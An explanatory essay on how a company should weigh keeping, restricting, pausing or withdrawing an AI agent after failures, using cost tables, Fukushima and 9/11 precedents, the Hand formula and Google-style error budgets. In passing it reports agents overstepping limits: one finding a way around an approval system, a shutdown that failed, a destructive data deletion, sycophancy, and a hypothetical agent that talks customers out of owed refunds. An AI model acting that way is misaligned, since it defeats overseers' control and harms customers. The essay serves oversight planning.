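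Before the attacks, Americans had been driving about 0.9% more each month than a year earlier. From October to December, the increase was 2.8%. On rural interstate highways, which carry much of the long-distance traffic, the increase went from 1% to 5.2%. Gigerenzer compared fatal crashes with the monthly averages for 1996–2000, after adding nine a month because crashes in 2001 had already been slightly above those averages. Over 12 months, there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected. At 1.06 deaths per crash, that makes about 1,595 deaths, six times the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes. Driving and crashes returned to normal after a year.

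Gigerenzer stressed that this is only an estimate, because a study without an experiment can't rule out every other explanation. New security checks also made flying slower, so fear may not account for all the extra driving. Other psychologists found no significant national rise in driving or road deaths in the last three months of 2001, but their test of miles driven had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size they measured. In *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009) controlled for trends, weather and road conditions, and estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001. That is about three times Gigerenzer's figure for the same months, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

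The harm also depends on what people do instead of using the tool. After bombers killed about 200 people on trains in Madrid in 2004, Spaniards avoided trains for two months, but they also drove less, and fatal road accidents fell. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, by Ayton, Murray and Hampton, found that people used the Underground less and cycled more after the London bombings of 2005. Over six months, cyclist casualties rose by 214, or 15.4%, but there was no detectable increase in car accidents.

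*When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* argues that people who fear sudden mass deaths more than gradual ones are not necessarily biased. But even if a fear of plane crashes is reasonable, it doesn't make driving safer than flying.

Japan's shutdown of its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident in March 2011 is a second case. The reactors had supplied about 30% of the country's electricity. Power companies went back to old and expensive thermal plants and raised prices by 5% to 6% a year, while the government urged people to use less power. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) found that the higher prices led to more deaths in winter but not in summer. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) argues that prices were only a small factor, because they explain just 10% to 30% of the fall in electricity use.

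He and Tanaka compared regions with different targets for saving electricity. In 2011 the target was 15% around Tokyo, while Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, had no target. Extreme temperatures killed more people where targets were higher, especially in summer, when the government was asking households to use less air conditioning. They estimate that the campaigns led to nearly 7,710 premature deaths a year.

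In *Heat-Related Mortality in Japan after the 2011 Fukushima Disaster*, Kim, Gasparrini and colleagues (2017) found the opposite for heat. Heat-related deaths fell by 5% to 9% in the 15 prefectures that cut their electricity use most. Their data end in 2012, and people may have taken more care in hot weather after hearing so much about power shortages. Still, the conflicting results are a good reason not to treat 7,710 as an established figure. Neither that figure nor the winter result shows that Japan was wrong to stop the reactors, because neither accounts for the harm that another accident might have done.

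Before withdrawing an AI agent, a company should therefore ask what people will use instead. In the records example, withdrawal has a net benefit of zero only if the same staff can take the work back at the old cost. If they have left, and temporary workers cost $2 more per task, withdrawal leaves the company $200,000 a year worse off than before it had the agent. Employees who miss the agent may also turn to AI services on their personal accounts, where the company can't set permissions or see what went wrong.

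### The three responses compared

Suppose the company restricts the agent, for example by requiring an employee to approve risky commands. The restriction costs a tenth of the agent's benefit and prevents nine tenths of the deletions. The agent then brings in $360,000 a year instead of $400,000, and the average loss falls from $150,000 to $15,000:

$360,000 − $15,000 = $345,000

The table compares this with the other two responses. The second row assumes that one deletion in 20 costs $10 million, which raises the mean loss per deletion to $642,500. The last two rows use the $150,000 loss again, with the two ends of the 95% interval for the failure rate after one deletion.

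| Deletions per year without a restriction | Keep unchanged | Restrict | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $250,000 | $345,000 | $0 |
| 1, with the heavier tail | −$242,500 | $295,750 | $0 |
| 0.03 | $396,000 | $360,000 | $0 |
| 5.6 | −$436,000 | $276,000 | $0 |

Restricting the agent is better than keeping it unchanged if the restriction prevents more than $40,000 of losses a year, which happens above about 0.3 deletions a year. It is also better than withdrawing the agent unless the remaining losses reach $360,000 a year, which would take 24 deletions. The company therefore needs only a rough estimate of the failure rate to choose the restriction. If the true rate is only 0.03 deletions a year, the restriction will cost about $36,000 a year more than it saves, a modest price for protection against a higher rate.

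The company is less likely to know how well the restriction works. With ordinary losses, the restriction has to prevent only 27% of deletions to be better than no restriction. With the heavier tail, it must prevent at least 44% to be better than withdrawal. If it prevented only a third, the company would lose about $68,000 a year while overestimating its safety.

Narrow restrictions are often the best value. If only 1,000 of the 100,000 tasks require permission to delete anything, the company can give those tasks back to its staff and have the database reject all delete commands from the agent. It would give up $4,000 in savings and keep $396,000.

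### When no restriction is good enough

Some tools do harm with the same ability that makes them useful. For example, an agent that clears out old customer accounts has to be able to delete them. The company can keep backups and limit how many accounts the agent deletes at once, but the agent can't do its job without permission to delete.

Supervision can also cost more than the tool saves. If the tool saves $4 a task, but an employee has to check every task against the original documents at a cost of $4.50 each, the company loses 50 cents a task even if the tool makes no mistakes.

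Even an effective restriction may leave too much risk. With the heavier tail, the restriction lowers the chance of a $10 million loss within ten years from 39% to about 5%. A company with small reserves might still reasonably refuse to use the restricted agent, even though the agent gains an average of $296,000 a year.

The company may also be unable to tell whether a restriction works. If engineers can't reproduce a failure, they can't measure how well the restriction prevents it, and some agents find a way around their restrictions, as one of OpenAI's did with an approval system. The company should then suspend the agent while engineers look for a better safeguard, and withdraw the agent if they have no realistic chance of finding one.

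### When a pause is worth its cost

Pausing the agent for two weeks costs the company about $15,000 in lost savings ($400,000 ÷ 26). The true cost is slightly lower because the agent can't delete anything while it is paused. The engineers may learn something during the pause, but that justifies the cost only if it could change the decision.

The company can value the information by comparing the average result of choosing now with the average result of choosing after it knows whether the restriction works. Suppose the engineers are 80% sure that the restriction will prevent nine tenths of deletions. If they are wrong, it will prevent none and still reduce the tool's benefit by a tenth. The table shows results for one year.

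| | Ordinary losses | Heavier tail |
|---|---|---|
| Result if the restriction works (80% likely) | $345,000 | $295,750 |
| Result if it prevents nothing (20% likely) | $210,000 | −$282,500 |
| Average if the company restricts the agent now | $318,000 | $180,100 |
| Best choice once the company knows the restriction is useless | Keep unchanged: $250,000 | Withdraw: $0 |
| Average if the company finds out first | $326,000 | $236,600 |
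| Value of finding out | $8,000 | $56,500 |

With ordinary losses, a two-week pause isn't worth its $15,000 cost, because the worst the engineers can discover is that the restriction wastes $40,000 a year, and there is only a one in five chance of that. With the heavier tail, the pause is well worth the cost, because the same discovery would save the company from an average loss of $282,500.

These results depend on the assumptions. If the company expects to use the agent for three years and wouldn't otherwise notice that the restriction was useless, the information is worth about $24,000 even with ordinary losses. If the engineers have only a one-in-ten chance of settling the question in two weeks, the information is worth less than $6,000 in a year even with the heavier tail.

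Engineers can often investigate in a copy of the system while the restricted agent keeps working, so a pause isn't always necessary for learning. With the heavier tail, the agent would earn about $7,000 on average during those two weeks, even allowing for the chance that the restriction is useless. If the engineers can work in a copy, a pause protects the company from a loss during the investigation but doesn't help them learn more. That protection is valuable if the loss could bankrupt the company or injure somebody.

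Some investigations can't affect the choice. If a contract already requires the company to remove the agent's delete permission, the company has no reason to keep the agent switched off while engineers study whether removing that permission is a good idea. Withdrawing a tool, by contrast, prevents most further learning about it, as it would have done with natalizumab.

### Whether many small gains can justify one grave harm

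These calculations add up gains and losses no matter whose they are. American courts sometimes do the same when deciding whether someone was negligent, using a formula from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker's propeller and sank. Nearby tugs could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke loose, so nobody noticed the leak.

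Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P × L. The court decided that the owner should have had somebody aboard during daylight working hours, and left open whether it needed anyone there at night.

In the records example, the restriction is a burden of $40,000 that prevents $135,000 in expected losses, so by Hand's formula the company should adopt it. Withdrawing the agent after that would sacrifice another $360,000 to prevent another $15,000, so the formula does not require it. But negligence law is mainly about harm to others, so the company should count its customers' losses as well as its own in L.

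*The Disaggregated Hand Formula* criticizes the practice of adding up different people's burdens. In the 1970s, Ford argued that it didn't have to fit an $11 safety feature to its Pintos, because this would cost $137 million in total and prevent only $49.5 million in harm. A jury found Ford negligent anyway.

The article also gives an invented case in which a company can spend $1,001 to remove a 10% risk of $10,000 in damage to the property of a town's only resident. The expected loss is $1,000, so removing the risk would cost $1 more than the expected damage. But the company's 100 shareholders would pay only $10.01 each, while the resident bears the entire expected loss. The article proposes comparing individuals first, beginning with the person who would bear the largest burden and the person with the largest expected loss, and deciding by totals only when individual stakes are roughly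 equal. This method doesn't always favor the potential victims. A seller might not have to spend $10,000 of her own money to spare a million buyers a 1% risk of a $1 paper cut, even if the buyers' total expected loss is slightly larger.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave a more radical argument in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, Jones is trapped in great pain under equipment at a television station during a World Cup broadcast, and rescuers can free him only by interrupting it. Dougherty's *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* uses a version in which billions of viewers would miss the climax of the final. Scanlon holds that the rescuers should free Jones however many people are watching, because nobody suffers the sum of the viewers' disappointments and no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's. If Scanlon is right, 100,000 savings of $4 can't justify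 a grave injury to one person.

However, the argument could forbid almost everything if people applied it to ordinary risks. A large delivery company can be nearly certain that one of its vans will eventually kill someone, though each customer gains only a little convenience. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, concludes that many principles of this kind are aggregation under another name. The rest work only in a few odd cases and would rule out all action if people extended them to everyday conduct.

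Some philosophers who share Scanlon's approach reply that we should compare each person's prospects before anyone knows who will suffer. Suppose 100,000 customers each save $4 a year because of the agent, and one of them, whom nobody can identify in advance, suffers harm worth $150,000. Each customer has good reason to accept the agent, because the expected loss is $1.50 and the saving is $4. Jones's case is different because the rescuers already know that he is the one in pain.

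This reply doesn't help when the people at risk gain nothing. Suppose the harm can fall only on 100 people whose records the company holds but who aren't its customers. The total is the same, but each of them now has an expected loss of $1,500 and no savings. Road workers have a similar complaint about robotaxis that enter closed lanes.

Total harm must matter to some extent, because looking only at each person's prospects can also lead to a conclusion most people would reject. Suppose a government can either save one man from certainly losing a leg or prevent one death among 40 million people, and nobody knows who would die. Each of the 40 million has only a tiny risk, so the man has the strongest complaint. If only prospects mattered, the government should save his leg and let someone die.

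For most decisions about AI tools, an organization can reasonably add up gains and losses if the people at risk share the gains and money can repair the harm. If someone faces a serious risk and gains nothing, the organization should reduce that risk or obtain the person's consent, even if the tool's total gains exceed its losses. If the tool is hurting an identifiable person now, for example by publishing a customer's address, the organization should stop it immediately, even if that causes a delay for everyone else.

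### A rule to fix before any incident

Managers who have just dealt with a vivid failure may overreact, and managers whose budgets depend on the tool may do too little. The organization can limit both problems by agreeing on its response in advance. For the company in the records example, the rule might look like this:

| | Minor | Serious | Grave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Staff can correct it for less than $1,000 | Loss of customer data, or any other cost of $1,000 or more | Injury, exposure of private data, or a loss the company might not survive |
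| Trigger | Errors exceed a four-week budget | One incident | One incident, or one near miss that only luck prevented |
| First response | No changes to the agent except repairs | Remove the permission or type of task involved | Stop the agent everywhere |
| Who may order it | The agent's manager | Any engineer on duty | Any employee |
| Deadline for review | Four weeks | Five working days | One working day, then every week |
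| Condition for return | Errors are back within the budget | Engineers have reproduced the failure, and the corrected agent passes 300 replays | The same, plus a technical barrier and approval from someone who isn't responsible for the agent's savings |

The exact figures matter less than writing them down before an incident happens. If the harm is still unclear, as it was in the first hours of the PocketOS case, staff should use the worst class that seems realistic and correct it at the review.

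Many people should be able to stop the agent, because a day without it costs only about $1,100. An employee is right to stop it for a day if doing so has more than about a 0.7% chance of preventing a $150,000 deletion. A mistaken restart can cost far more, so fewer people should be able to restart the agent. Staff also need to practice stopping it, because a shutdown can fail when it is needed, as OpenAI's did in September.

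Without a deadline, a suspension can turn into a withdrawal that nobody decided on, at a cost of about $7,700 a week. At each review, the reviewers should choose one of the four responses and set a new deadline if they extend a suspension. The rule should also set a default in case they don't decide. For example, the company could let restrictions for minor errors lapse but keep the agent off after a grave incident.

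Before bringing back an agent it has withdrawn, a company should require evidence about what caused the failure. A month without failures is not evidence if the agent was switched off. The company can then bring the agent back in stages and watch it more closely at first, as doctors monitored patients when natalizumab returned. A staged return reveals common faults quickly, but rare ones take longer to appear.

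### How error budgets work, and where they fail

The budget for minor errors comes from Google's engineers, who use it to run large online services. They set a target, such as answering 99.9% of requests correctly, and the error budget is the 0.1% that may fail. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, applies this to a game service that receives a million requests in four weeks, so its budget is 1,000 errors. If errors exceed the budget, the team halts all changes except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service meets its target again. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must investigate it and address the root cause. The chief technology officer settles disagreements.

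The agent in the records example does about 7,700 tasks in four weeks. If the company accepts a wrong contract date in 1% of them, its error budget is 77. If someone rewrites the agent's instructions and 20 wrong dates appear the next morning, the team has to find out why, because those errors use 26% of the budget even though the agent is still meeting its target. If the four-week total reaches 78, the company stops changing the agent's instructions, permissions and connected systems. It keeps using the agent, because at $100 each those errors have cost $7,800, compared with about $31,000 in savings.

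A freeze on changes makes sense at Google, where, according to Thurgood, changes cause roughly 70% of outages. It is less useful to a company using an agent whose developer can replace the model at any time, unless the company can insist on a fixed version.

Google Cloud (2018) describes a full freeze as drastic and suggests alternatives. A team that normally spends 5% of its time on reliability could raise that to 50% until the service meets its target. In Google Cloud's hypothetical scenarios, the response escalates at set thresholds, starting with automatic alerts and then a request for the developers' help. Google's reliability engineers block new releases only if the 30-day budget has run out and nobody has found the root cause.

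Error budgets are a good defense against overreacting to ordinary mistakes, because the team has agreed beforehand how many it can tolerate. They work badly for catastrophic harm because every error counts the same. In the example, a deletion and a wrong date that costs $100 would each use up 1 of the 77 permitted errors.

Google's *Embracing Risk* illustrates this limit by comparing a contacts app that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to someone else. Even if the number of errors is the same, engineers should be willing to take the whole service down in the second case.

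The company could weight each error by its cost. A $150,000 deletion would then count as 1,500 wrong dates, about 19 times the budget. But weighting doesn't help when even one failure is unacceptable. A budget of one death a year would let a team carry on as usual after the first death. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* calls 100% the wrong reliability target for nearly everything, but makes exceptions for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes.

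An unspent budget is also poor evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely. After four weeks without a deletion, the true deletion rate could still be about 14 times the break-even rate.

### Failures that the rule did not foresee

People who write a rule in advance can include only the failures they have thought of. OpenAI, for example, had not made sycophancy a reason to block the GPT-4o update. The company in the records example might similarly miss an agent that talks customers out of refunds they are owed, because no data is lost, nobody is injured and each refund is too small to count as serious. Fixed rules also lead to arguments about what they cover. A manager who wants to keep the agent running may insist that a deletion isn't a "loss of customer data" if a backup exists.

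Defining the classes by harm instead of by mechanism only partly solves the problem, because the harm itself may be new. Leaving every decision to managers' judgment would bring back the errors the rule is supposed to prevent. The company can instead keep the rule and add a provision that any event the engineers had considered impossible counts as serious until the review, even if it did little damage.

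The rule can also let staff respond more strictly than the table requires until the next review, while requiring anyone who wants to respond more leniently to give a written reason and get approval from outside the team. This will cause some false alarms. One that stops the agent for a full week costs about $7,700, so the company can afford several a year if strict responses occasionally prevent a $150,000 loss. It should still count these stops, because if ten in a row reveal nothing new, staff are probably reacting to whatever has frightened them lately.

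A company can find gaps in its rule without much effort by applying it to imaginary cases, like Google Cloud's scenarios, before a real one occurs. It can also use public incidents. The PocketOS deletion would count as serious under the rule above, and perhaps as grave for a small firm. An agent that did what OpenAI's did in the Medicare breach would trigger a full stop, but only after somebody detected it. Sycophancy would probably trigger nothing unless the company also reviews a tool when its own testers repeatedly object.

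Thurgood's example policy requires the team to review it on a set date about a year after approval. A company should revise its rule sooner if it gives the agent a new permission or a new kind of task. It should not revise the rule during an incident, when the managers who would benefit from a looser trigger may be the ones rewriting it.
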